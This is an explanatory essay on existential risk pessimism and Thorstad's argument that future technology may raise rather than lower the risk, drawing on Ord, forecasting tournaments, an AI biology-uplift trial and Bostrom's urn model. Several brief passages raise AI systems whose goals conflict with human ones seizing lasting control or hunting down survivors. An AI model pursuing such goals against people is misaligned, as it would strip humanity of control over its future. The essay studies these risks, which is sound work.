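# Existential risk pessimism and whether future technology will raise or lower the risk

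## What existential risk pessimism claims, and the problem it faces

Existential risk pessimism is the view that humanity runs a very high risk this century of going extinct or of permanently losing its chance of a good future. The usual working figure is 20 per cent. Pessimists mostly blame technology. Humans had no means of destroying themselves for nearly all of their history. They have had nuclear weapons since 1945, and many pessimists expect engineered diseases and advanced artificial intelligence to be more dangerous.

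But this reason seems to apply even more strongly to later centuries, because technology is still developing. If powerful technology makes the present dangerous, more powerful technology should make the future more dangerous still, so a pessimist who expects the risk to fall needs to explain what will change. The philosopher David Thorstad made this objection in *High risk, low reward* (2023), an article in *Philosophy and Public Affairs*.

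Whether future technology will raise or lower existential risk affects the case for spending heavily on humanity's survival. Much of that case rests on the very long future that survival would make possible. A civilisation that faces the same risk in every century, or a growing one, probably won't last that long.

### Basic terms

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) gives two examples besides extinction: a permanent worldwide collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked his readers to compare a war that kills 99% of people with a war that kills everyone. The first war would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt, even if that took centuries. Risks from human activity, such as engineered pandemics, are called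 anthropogenic, while risks from asteroid impacts and naturally occurring diseases are called natural.

Per-century risk is the probability of existential catastrophe in a given century, provided none has happened before it. Cumulative risk is the probability of at least one existential catastrophe over a whole stretch of centuries. Even if per-century risk stays constant, cumulative risk grows with the number of centuries. Suppose per-century risk stays at 20%. Humanity then has an 80% chance of surviving one century, a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) of surviving two, about an 11% chance of surviving ten, and about a 1% chance (0.8 to the twentieth power) of surviving twenty. Cumulative risk over those twenty centuries is therefore almost 99%.

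If risk instead starts at the same 20% but halves every century, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe is about 65%. An estimate of this century's risk alone is therefore not enough to distinguish the two futures. Confusing risk per century with cumulative risk also distorts estimates of how much good a safety measure does, and Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, counts a focus on cumulative risk among the common errors. Cutting cumulative risk over a million years by even one percentage point would require very low risk in nearly all of those ten thousand centuries, but most of what people can do today affects only the next one or two.

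Risks also differ in how they depend on time. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, traces this distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A state risk is a danger that continues for as long as some condition lasts. If nobody can deflect asteroids, the chance of a collision by 2030 is higher than the chance of one by 2029. Nuclear arsenals also pose a state risk, since they might be used in any year that people keep them. A transition risk is a danger that people face once, when they move from one technological condition to another. The usual example is the arrival of very capable AI. The threat begins when that AI arrives, and delaying its arrival by ten years does not in itself make the threat larger.

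The entry suggests that most existential risk comes from transitions, since most of it comes from human activity. That doesn't follow, because nuclear arsenals are human-made but pose a state risk. The distinction between state and transition risks still matters. A single dangerous transition might be followed by safety, but a long series of inventions, each with its own dangerous transition, would keep per-century risk as high as any standing arsenal could.

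### From Sagan to Thorstad

The phrase "time of perils" comes from *Pale Blue Dot*, the astronomer Carl Sagan's (1994) book about the human future in space. Sagan imagined a sequence of events that many planets might share. Life evolves, intelligence follows, and the inhabitants discover science and find that it can save or take lives on an unprecedented scale. Some civilisations limit what their members may do and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others are less lucky or less prudent and perish.

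One page before the passage that gave the time of perils its name, Sagan listed dangers that people had recognised only after creating them. Industry began making CFCs in the 1920s and 1930s, and scientists found out in 1974 that they attack the ozone layer. Nuclear weapons date from 1945, but no one understood until 1983 what a thermonuclear war would do to the planet as a whole. Given this history and the technologies then under development, Sagan asked whether further dangers were not likely to come, "some perhaps even more serious". Thorstad later turned the same worry against the pessimists. Sagan described a fork in the road, without predicting that humanity would get through. He wrote of the outcome on Earth that "No one can say".

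In 2003, Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, put the chance that civilisation would collapse by 2100 at 50%. Collapse is less severe than existential catastrophe, because people may recover from it. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, put the risk of existential catastrophe this century at one in six. He blames a widening gap between humanity's power, which technology has multiplied, and its wisdom, which has grown slowly if at all. He calls the situation unsustainable and expects that within the next few centuries humanity will either act decisively to protect itself or, in all likelihood, lose its future.

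Calling a period of very high risk "unsustainable" means only that it must end, because humanity cannot survive many centuries of such risk. The period could end in catastrophe, so the fact that it must end gives no reason to expect a safe ending. Ord does expect a safe ending. He writes that his book is not pessimistic and describes himself as deeply optimistic about humanity's future. He still counts as a "pessimist" in this debate, where the term covers anyone who thinks the risk this century is very high, even if they are optimistic about later centuries.

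Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a working paper from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, turned Sagan's phrase into a testable hypothesis. The time of perils hypothesis is that existential risk is high now but will drop to a low level if humanity survives the dangerous period. The paper's abstract calls this "probably false", while *High risk, low reward* (2023) describes it more mildly as not well supported. The later claim is weaker because risk may still fall even if every known argument for a fall fails.

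### The argument step by step

The objection takes up one paragraph of the 2023 article, where Thorstad turns from his mathematical models to the evidence. Its steps are as follows.

1. Existential risk is high now because people have developed technologies of unprecedented destructive power.
2. Future technology will probably far outstrip present technology.
3. So, by the reasoning in step 1, future risk may well be higher than present risk.
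4. To resist this conclusion, the pessimist must argue that humanity will soon learn to manage the risks of new technology effectively.

Thorstad words step 3 cautiously, writing that the pessimist's argument "might be taken to suggest" that risk will be higher. He applies the pessimists' reason for alarm about the present to a later date and asks them to be consistent, without making a forecast of his own. The argument is hard for pessimists to dismiss because they have already accepted its main premise, but it gives no reason for concern to anyone who never accepted step 1.

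The steps can still be challenged. Step 1 simplifies what some pessimists say. Ord locates the danger in the gap between power and wisdom, which can close even while power keeps growing. Whether this possibility helps depends on whether wisdom will catch up, so Ord's version of the diagnosis leads to step 4.

Step 2 supports step 3 less strongly than it appears to. Technology far more powerful than today's need not be more dangerous to the same degree, because some of the new power will go into protection, as it has with vaccines and asteroid surveys. Sagan thought that the threatening technologies and the means of averting them come from the same source and are "racing neck and neck". If he is right, more technology does not by itself determine whether risk rises or falls. Risk could still rise, because a single successful attack can be enough for catastrophe, so a defence has to work every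 time.

Step 4 is plausible only if "learn to manage" is read broadly. People might become wiser, grow rich enough to pay for more safety, or spread to other planets so that no single disaster could reach them all. Thorstad discusses each possibility and finds none sufficient. He leaves out the possibility that advanced AI will end the danger, explaining in a footnote that the question is too big for one paper. That is a large omission, since some of the people he is arguing with rest their hopes on AI doing this.

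### Two meanings of "pessimism"

The word "pessimism" has also caused trouble, because it can mean either that existential risk is very high this century or that it is very high in every century. Thorstad's 2022 working paper and his 2023 article both define it as a claim about this century. But the shorter version he put online for general readers in August 2022 defines it as the claim that "per-century" risk is very high, and his blog post *High Risk, Low Reward*, another popular summary, uses the same wording.

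Among the readers who objected in 2022, one pointed out that the published estimates of about one in six cover only the period up to about 2100, and doubted that the people who made them expect the same risk in every later century. Ord, who puts the risk at one in six for this century, certainly does not. He also gives humanity about an even chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe, and a constant risk of one in six per century would make that chance zero. Thorstad conceded that his wording was somewhat misleading. He had tried the narrower definition in an early draft, but had to repeat the assumption of constant risk so often that the text became clumsy and readers guessed the ending.

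From here on, "pessimism" means the view that existential risk is high this century. We then need evidence to tell whether risk will fall in later centuries or stay high. Only this narrower meaning makes sense of the debate, because a pessimism that claimed high risk in every century would contradict the time of perils hypothesis by definition.

The slip also affects Thorstad's best-known conclusion, that pessimism lowers the value of reducing existential risk. His simplest models assume that risk stays the same forever, so a high risk this century means a high risk in every later century. Pessimism lowers the value in those models because the high risk persists, and a pessimist who expects the danger to pass has not accepted that assumption.

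### Three positions and two burdens

People who accept that present risk is very high can hold either of two views about the future. One is the time of perils hypothesis, which Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, calls important among people concerned with existential risk. The other is the persistent-risk view, which holds that risk will stay about as high as it is now, or rise, as technology advances.

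Others, including Thorstad, deny that present risk is so high. He does not count himself a pessimist, partly because he thinks people tend to underrate humanity's chances of recovering from a global catastrophe. In the article he grants the high estimates for the sake of argument, to meet the pessimist "on her own turf". People in this third camp can still worry that future inventions will be dangerous, but they have no high present risk to explain.

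A pessimist could respond to Thorstad by trying to show either that risk need not rise or that it will fall a long way. The first is easier, because it only requires showing that more powerful technology need not bring greater danger, for example by making a credible case that protection will keep pace with threats. That would answer the four-step argument above, even if risk never falls below its present level.

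Many pessimists also make a second claim that is harder to support, the astronomical value thesis. It holds that the best available ways of reducing existential risk today have astronomically high expected value, that is, value weighted by the probability of achieving it. The value is supposed to come from the immense future that would follow. If risk stays at 20% a century, a humanity that gets through this century can expect on average only four more. If risk falls to 1%, the average rises to 99 centuries, or roughly ten thousand years. That is about twice as long as recorded history, but a tiny part of the hundreds of millions of years for which Ord expects the Earth to remain habitable. To support the thesis in this way, a pessimist has to show that risk will fall far below 1% a century, and that it will do so before humanity has gone through many centuries of high risk.

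Not every pessimist carries the heavier burden. A one-in-five chance of catastrophe this century would be grave for people now alive and for their children, whatever happened afterwards. Thorstad accepts that reducing existential risk may be valuable even if his argument succeeds, but he disputes the claim that its value is astronomical.

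## Why present risk is thought to be unusually high

Pessimists arrive at figures like 20% by comparing the present with the past. Humans have lived with asteroids, volcanoes and plagues for hundreds of thousands of years without dying out, so the danger from nature in any one century must be small. If the total danger is now large, most of it must come from something new, and pessimists point to technology. Anyone can repeat the calculation behind the claim about nature, but the claim about technology depends much more on judgement, because people have lived with nuclear weapons for only about eighty years and have no experience of the inventions that pessimists fear most.

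### The natural rate of extinction

It is hard to estimate the risk of something that has never happened. One approach is to list the natural hazards, estimate the chance that each would kill everyone, and combine the results, but nobody can be sure that such a list is complete. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, relied on a single fact instead, which is that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. (The second author is the Toby Ord who wrote *The Precipice*.)

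Suppose natural causes had a 1% chance of ending humanity in every century. The chance of surviving 2,000 centuries would be 0.99^2000, or about two in a billion. At 0.1% a century, it would be about 14%. Humanity has survived that long, so the 1% rate is very hard to believe, while the 0.1% rate requires only a little luck.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues do the same calculation in years. If the annual extinction rate is μ, the chance of surviving for t years is e^(−μt), which they call the likelihood of μ. They compare this with the likelihood of a baseline rate of one in a hundred million per year, at which survival would have been almost certain, and reject any rate whose likelihood falls below a chosen fraction of the baseline's. A fraction of one in a million gives a very cautious upper limit on the natural risk. Raising the fraction to one in ten lowers that limit but leaves less confidence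 in it. The last column of this table converts their annual figures to per-century figures.

| Survival record | Fraction | Annual risk is below | Per-century risk is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | one in a million | 1 in 14,000 | 0.7% (1 in 140) |
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | one in ten | 1 in 87,000 | 0.1% (1 in 870) |
| Genus *Homo*, 2 million years | one in ten | 1 in 870,000 | 0.01% (1 in 8,700) |

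These estimates are upper bounds, so the true risk could be much lower. The lowest is the most debatable, because only the wider *Homo* lineage survived those two million years. Several species within it died out, including *Homo habilis*, which lasted about 700,000 years.

The main objection is that the record might be misleading, because a species can only date its own fossils if it has survived long enough to develop science. If that takes 200,000 years, every species that looks back will find a long history of survival. This would be true even if natural risk were enormous and nearly all the others died young, in which case our own long record would be due to luck.

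Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that if natural risk were enormous, the few species that developed science before dying out would mostly have done so unusually early, so they would usually find a short record of survival. In one of their examples, science takes a million years to arrive on average, while extinction typically comes within a thousand. The rare species that succeeds then does so after about a thousand years, whereas humans have survived for 200,000. In the simplest version of their model, correcting for the bias less than doubles the ceilings on natural risk, however slowly science tends to develop, and raises the most cautious ceiling by only about a fifth.

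Their reply fails if science takes a fixed length of time that no species can shorten. Surviving that long would then be a precondition of asking the question, so it would not be evidence about the risk. The three researchers find a fixed time implausible because chance affects nearly every biological and cultural process. They also cite archaeological evidence. Symbolic art and other modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but there is evidence of artwork and advanced tools in parts of Africa from as early as 164,000 years ago. If some human communities were more than 100,000 years ahead of others, it seems possible that science could have started much earlier.

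Other evidence is less open to this objection and also fits the ceilings. Fossils suggest that a typical mammal species has at most about a 1 in 5,600 chance of dying out in a given century. Asteroids at least five kilometres across strike the Earth about once in six million years. Very large volcanic eruptions happen once every 17,000 years, by one estimate. That rate is close to the most cautious ceiling, but such eruptions probably don't kill everyone. The most severe eruption of the past two million years happened about 74,000 years ago, and communities in South Africa did well before and after it.

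The calculation covers only dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk, so it doesn't apply to nuclear war, or even to a natural disease that now spreads by air travel. It also covers only extinction, so it sets no upper limit on the risk that a natural disaster permanently ends civilisation, which didn't exist for most of those 200,000 years.

### What changed in 1945

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose that one nuclear war in a thousand would cause human extinction through nuclear winter, a long period of cold and darkness after the war. The risk of extinction in 1962 would then have been at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious upper bound on all natural risks combined. Kennedy was guessing, and 1962 was not a typical year. But the example shows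 why pessimists think a single invention could pose more risk than all natural dangers combined, even if its use would very rarely kill everyone.

Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, from *The Precipice*, follow the same pattern.

| Source of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| All natural risks together | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | about 1 in 1,000 |
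| Engineered pandemics | about 1 in 30 |
| Advanced AI | about 1 in 10 |
| All sources together | about 1 in 6 |

His figure for natural risks is close to the lowest of the three ceilings above. The dangerous period began with nuclear weapons, but they contribute little to his total. Engineered pandemics and AI account for about four-fifths of it.

Ord worries about engineered diseases and AI for different reasons. Evolution tends to limit how deadly a natural disease becomes, because a germ that kills its hosts too quickly has fewer chances to spread. Someone who designs a disease as a weapon can ignore that limit. On AI, Ord argues that humans control their own future mainly because no other species matches their mental abilities. If people build AI systems that surpass those abilities and whose goals conflict with human ones, they may lose that control for good.

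Ord's figures are judgements of how strongly to expect an event, given the evidence. They are not measured frequencies, because nobody has observed enough centuries with engineered diseases to count how often they end badly. Careful people can weigh the same evidence and reach very different numbers. For instance, the 2019 paper repeats a rough suggestion of a 1% chance of 20 degrees of warming, which would make most of the planet uninhabitable. A year later Ord, who helped write that paper, put the entire existential risk from climate change over the next century at 0.1%.

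Older estimates were similar. *High risk, low reward* cites a survey of participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 19%. That is slightly higher than Ord's total, even though extinction is a narrower outcome than existential catastrophe. The survey is now mainly of historical interest, because it asked people who had chosen to attend a conference on catastrophe and took place long before the recent advances in AI.

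### The forecasting tournament of 2022

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, made a more careful attempt to collect such judgements. Its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the main results. The institute recruited 89 specialists in fields including AI, nuclear weapons and biology, and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. From June to October, the participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and revised them.

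Rewarding accuracy was difficult because nobody can pay out in 2100, and nobody could ever be paid for correctly predicting extinction. One contributor to an EA Forum discussion, *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, reports that some forecasters have joked about betting low for this reason. The organisers therefore paid participants for explanations that persuaded others and for correctly predicting what other participants would say.

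The median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a catastrophe, meaning an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a few years, the medians were 20% and 9%. The two groups disagreed least about nuclear war and most about AI, for which the specialists gave a 3% chance of extinction and the superforecasters 0.38%.

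The individual estimates behind these medians also vary enormously. According to a reader's comment on another EA Forum post, *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, participants' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI, excluding seven participants, ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal article about the tournament, report that four months of discussion left the specialists and superforecasters roughly where they had started. The organisers had hoped that the specialists' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would bring the two groups together, according to *The Extinction Tournament*, Astral Codex Ten's blog post on the results. Karger and colleagues think the persistent disagreement would be puzzling if the participants had been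 weighing the evidence methodically, but less so if people look for support for what they already believe, especially when no one will be able to check their forecasts for decades. In favour of the second explanation, they found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried the others were.

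Some participants give more ordinary explanations. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, they complain that the written discussion was slow and laborious, and that replies could take more than a week. About half of the specialists dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters. The specialists were also not a random sample of their fields. About 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about existential risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

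One way to try to settle the matter is to compare how well the two groups predict. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists had given it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

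This counts somewhat against the superforecasters' low estimate of the risk from AI, because they more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction from AI when asked to suppose that very advanced AI arrives by 2070. But specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and accuracy had no clear relation to how much existential risk a person expected. Individual forecasters also did no better than a simple rule that predicts no change. So the early results give little reason to trust either group's forecasts for 2100.

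### Forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public from May and June 2026. The survey asked about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years, not about extinction. The experts gave separate forecasts for two scenarios. In one, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the other, AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

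| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

With rapid AI progress, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share fell to about 30%. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a smaller disaster would come first and frighten governments into acting.

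A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity is still far from extinction. In the 2022 tournament, specialists' median forecast of extinction was about 30% of their median forecast of catastrophe, and for superforecasters the proportion was about 11%. If the same proportions applied to the 15% figure, the chance of extinction would be roughly 2% to 5%. This comparison is rough and spans different groups of people, but it suggests that a 20% forecast of extinction would be well above what most of these experts expect, even if AI advances quickly.

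Some surveys give much more alarming numbers because they measure a broader range of harms. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a panel of 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk have at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The risks the study discusses include fraud and loss of privacy, which can do enormous damage without killing anyone, so these percentages aren't comparable to forecasts of mass death.

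### What AI can do for an attacker now

Many pessimists fear that AI will let people with no training make dangerous diseases. AI models do well on written tests of biological knowledge. But making a virus also takes practical skill, and until recently hardly anyone had tested whether AI helps with that.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public trial so far of AI assistance for novices in biology. In the summer of 2025 they brought 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to a lab in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They randomly assigned about half to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally screen for dangerous requests.

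The participants worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that together imitate building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three central tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA from fragments, and producing a type of virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells. Nobody gave them instructions or told them which materials to use.

Before the trial began, the researchers chose completion of all three central tasks as their main measure. AI made no detectable difference on it. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 people without it (6.6%). Other results showed some signs of a smaller benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and a higher share of it reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The clearest difference was in keeping cells alive, which 69% of the AI group managed, compared with 55% of the others.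 The researchers later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.6.

The trial was too small to settle the question. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the central tasks. Because so few people in either group did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It gives better evidence against a huge benefit than against a moderate one.

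AI seems to help much more with work at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of computer-based biosecurity tasks. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The contrast with the laboratory trial suggests that practical skill is still a barrier. In that trial, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, which a beginner may not know enough to question.

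The laboratory trial tested models from mid-2025, so its result should not be treated as reassurance about the future. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case, noting that newer tools built for biology make fewer errors and that people will get better at using AI. But the trial also left out steps an attacker would have to complete, which include obtaining the materials, setting up a laboratory and carrying out the process from start to finish.

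Some recent decisions by developers and governments suggest growing concern about the newest models. AI companies set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger precautions. In the 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, some forecasters saw the AI company Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that AI had reached such a threshold. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. These decisions are evidence of what a company and a government feared, but a trial of what the models can do in an attacker's hands would be stronger evidence.

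The harm from computer crime is easier to count. Reported losses in the United States reached nearly $21 billion in 2025, about twice the figure for 2022. The surveyed experts expected losses of about $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. They also expected cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure to be among the most likely causes of a major AI disaster, defined as at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Humanity could survive many events of that size.

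### Doubts about the high estimates

Killing everyone is much harder than killing a great many people. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review article, points out that a catastrophe would have to reach virtually all humans across the very wide range of environments they live in, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. Human efforts to respond would also have to fail. Tournament participants considered similar arguments about AI, including that millions of people live in remote places and a hostile AI would have little to gain from spending resources to hunt them down.

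Thorstad doubts the high estimates of extinction risk from biology in particular, and he has some support among the superforecasters. Their median estimate was a 0.01% chance that an engineered disease causes extinction by 2100, hundreds of times lower than Ord's figure for existential catastrophe from the same source. They thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as an engineered disease to end humanity, whereas Ord thinks engineered disease is about thirty times as dangerous as nuclear war.

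Pessimists can partly answer this by pointing out that the tournament did not ask about existential catastrophes that leave survivors, such as a permanent collapse or a lasting takeover by AI, so its extinction forecasts probably understate existential risk as Ord defines it. But the size of the gap is also uncertain, because nobody knows how likely the survivors of a terrible war or pandemic would be to rebuild.

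There is a more general reason to doubt every estimate in this debate, including the low ones. Weather forecasters improve because they find out the next day whether they were right. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) observe in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback in this field comes slowly and has few good substitutes. No one can build a record of correctly predicting human extinction, because no forecaster would survive it.

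The wording of a question can also change the answer enormously. When the organisers of the 2022 tournament surveyed the public, the median estimate of one extinction risk was 5% among people who answered in percentages and about 1 in 15 million among those who answered in odds. The two versions also gave different examples of probabilities, which may explain part of the gap. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute argued that specialists and superforecasters are probably less easily swayed, because they have thought about the topic before or are used to working with probabilities. A reader replied that even an effect a thousand times smaller than the public survey's would matter a great deal. The tournament didn't test how much wording sways either group.

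The 20% figure is best treated as an assumption that many informed people find reasonable and many others find far too high. The claim that most of the risk comes from human activity rather than nature is much more secure. A pessimist who accepts 20% believes the risk is nearly thirty times the most cautious upper bound on the risk of natural extinction. Even the superforecasters, who put the total risk at only 1%, thought extinction from nuclear war was roughly ten times as likely as extinction from natural causes, and extinction from AI several times likelier than extinction from nuclear war.

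Thorstad's objection depends on the claim that most of the danger comes from technology. If most of it came from nature, technological progress would be a reason for hope, since people could learn to deflect asteroids and cure new diseases.

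## Why more advanced technology could raise the risk further

Thorstad infers the dangers of future technology directly from the dangers of present technology. That inference is plausible only if technical progress can add to the risk, which it could do in at least four ways. People might invent technologies more dangerous than any that exist now. Powers that only a few governments hold might spread to millions of people. Old dangers might remain as new ones arrive. Technologies built for protection might themselves be dangerous.

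### Inventions still to come

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is a possible idea or invention. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

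Bostrom's main evidence that humanity has been lucky is the atomic bomb. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard and expensive to make. That difficulty comes from physics rather than policy, and the physicist Leo Szilard had no way of knowing about it in 1933, when he first thought of a nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. Secrecy would have failed sooner or later, because other scientists would have made the same discovery. Governments could have tried to confiscate glass and batteries, but probably only after several cities had been destroyed.

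Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, the world cannot reliably solve problems that need global cooperation, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom's main remedies, far more intensive policing and stronger global government, would each change part of this condition.

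He describes four types of vulnerability.

- Mass destruction becomes easy enough for a few malicious people to carry out (Type-1). The bomb made from glass and a battery is his example. A technology can also qualify by being harder to use but more destructive. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort produced a disease that could kill billions, civilisation would probably last only a few years.
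- Powerful actors gain a strong incentive to use destructive weapons (Type-2a). By the mid-1960s, each superpower could strike back after a surprise nuclear attack, partly because its enemy could not find its submarines. If submarines had been easy to track, the side that attacked first might have escaped retaliation, and each side would have had a reason to attack before the other did.
- A great many people gain an incentive to do slight damage that adds up to a disaster (Type-2b). Bostrom imagines a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, in which ordinary fuel use causes 15 or 20 degrees of warming.
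- A technology carries a hidden risk that nobody intends or expects (Type-0). His example is a physics experiment that converts the Earth into an exotic form of matter. Physicists consider the chance of this negligible, but experts do sometimes miscalculate. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, American scientists predicted an explosion of about 6 megatons. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute, and the actual explosion was 15 megatons.

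Even if the hypothesis is true, it doesn't imply existential catastrophe. Bostrom defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than 50% lasting over a decade. Humanity could recover from either. He mentions a stricter version about existential catastrophe, but mostly discusses the milder one. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

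The urn analogy also doesn't include an estimate of how common black balls are. If, for illustration, one major invention in a thousand were a black ball, a century with 20 major inventions would carry about a 2% risk, and a century with 200 would carry about an 18% risk. Faster discovery could therefore raise the risk per century even if the typical invention became no more dangerous.

Thousands of years of safe experience with inventions such as pottery and ploughs are weak evidence about inventions that depend on science nobody has yet done. The human survival record is good evidence about the risk from asteroids and volcanoes because those hazards have stayed much the same, but inventions change in kind. Nobody could have developed nuclear fission, for example, before modern physics.

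Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, raises a similar worry in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024). He asks whether people will ever discover "recipes for ruin", simple and inexpensive instructions that an ordinary person or small group could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. He thinks they probably will if discovery continues under present institutions, though he admits that he doesn't argue for this in detail and that his belief rests largely on intuition. In his experience, physicists and chemists tend to have a feeling for how much power is hidden in matter, while many economists don't. That difference may explain some of the disagreement about existential risk, but outsiders can't use it to tell whose intuition is right.

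### More people able to cause a catastrophe

Only nine states have nuclear weapons. If a technology gave comparable power to many individuals, the risk could rise steeply without any further invention. Sotos (2017) models this possibility in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, which examines how long civilisations survive, on Earth or elsewhere, once they have advanced biotechnology.

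Let N be the number of people able to cause a catastrophe, and let p be the chance that each of them does so in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that civilisation survives one year is (1 − p)^N, and the chance that it survives t years is (1 − p)^(Nt), which is very close to e^(−Npt).

Suppose a million people have the power and each has a 1 in 100 million chance of using it in a given year. The risk is then about 1% a year. The chance of surviving a hundred such years is about e^(−1), or 37%, so the risk over a century is about 63%. The next table changes only the number of people.

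| People able to cause a catastrophe | Risk per year | Risk per century | Years until catastrophe is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1% | about 6,900 |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% | about 690 |
| 1 million | 1% | 63% | about 69 |
| 10 million | 9.5% | over 99.99% | about 7 |

At this level of individual danger, about 220,000 capable people would produce the pessimist's 20% a century.

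Sotos based his estimate of how many people might have the necessary skills partly on the number who publish biomedical research. Even with optimistic assumptions about human motives, his model gives civilisation a median survival time of decades to centuries. He adds that only one civilisation in 10^24 would remain after 80 median survival times. This assumes that the danger never eases, so the number of survivors halves each time. He offers this as a possible reason why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations.

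These results depend heavily on the assumption that people act independently. If the million people in the example all belonged to one movement and acted together or not at all, the risk would be only 1 in 100 million a year. The risk could not exceed 1% a year however their actions were connected, because 1% is the sum of their individual chances. For a given value of p, then, independence is close to the worst case. Imitation could still increase the risk by raising p, if news of one attempt encouraged others.

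The 63% figure also depends on p being known. Suppose instead that p is equally likely to be zero or 2 in 100 million. The average p and the risk in the first year are unchanged, but the risk over the century falls to about 43%. Several decades without a disaster would then be some evidence that p is zero.

The example also leaves out defence. If vaccines, policing and other protection stopped 99 of every 100 attacks that would otherwise succeed, the risk would fall from 63% to 1% a century. Sotos accounts for this by treating the number of capable people as the result of a balance between attack and defence, so better defence lowers the number. But if protection always stops the same share of attacks, the risk will still rise as access spreads. In the example, a hundredfold rise in the number of capable people would bring the risk back to 63%.

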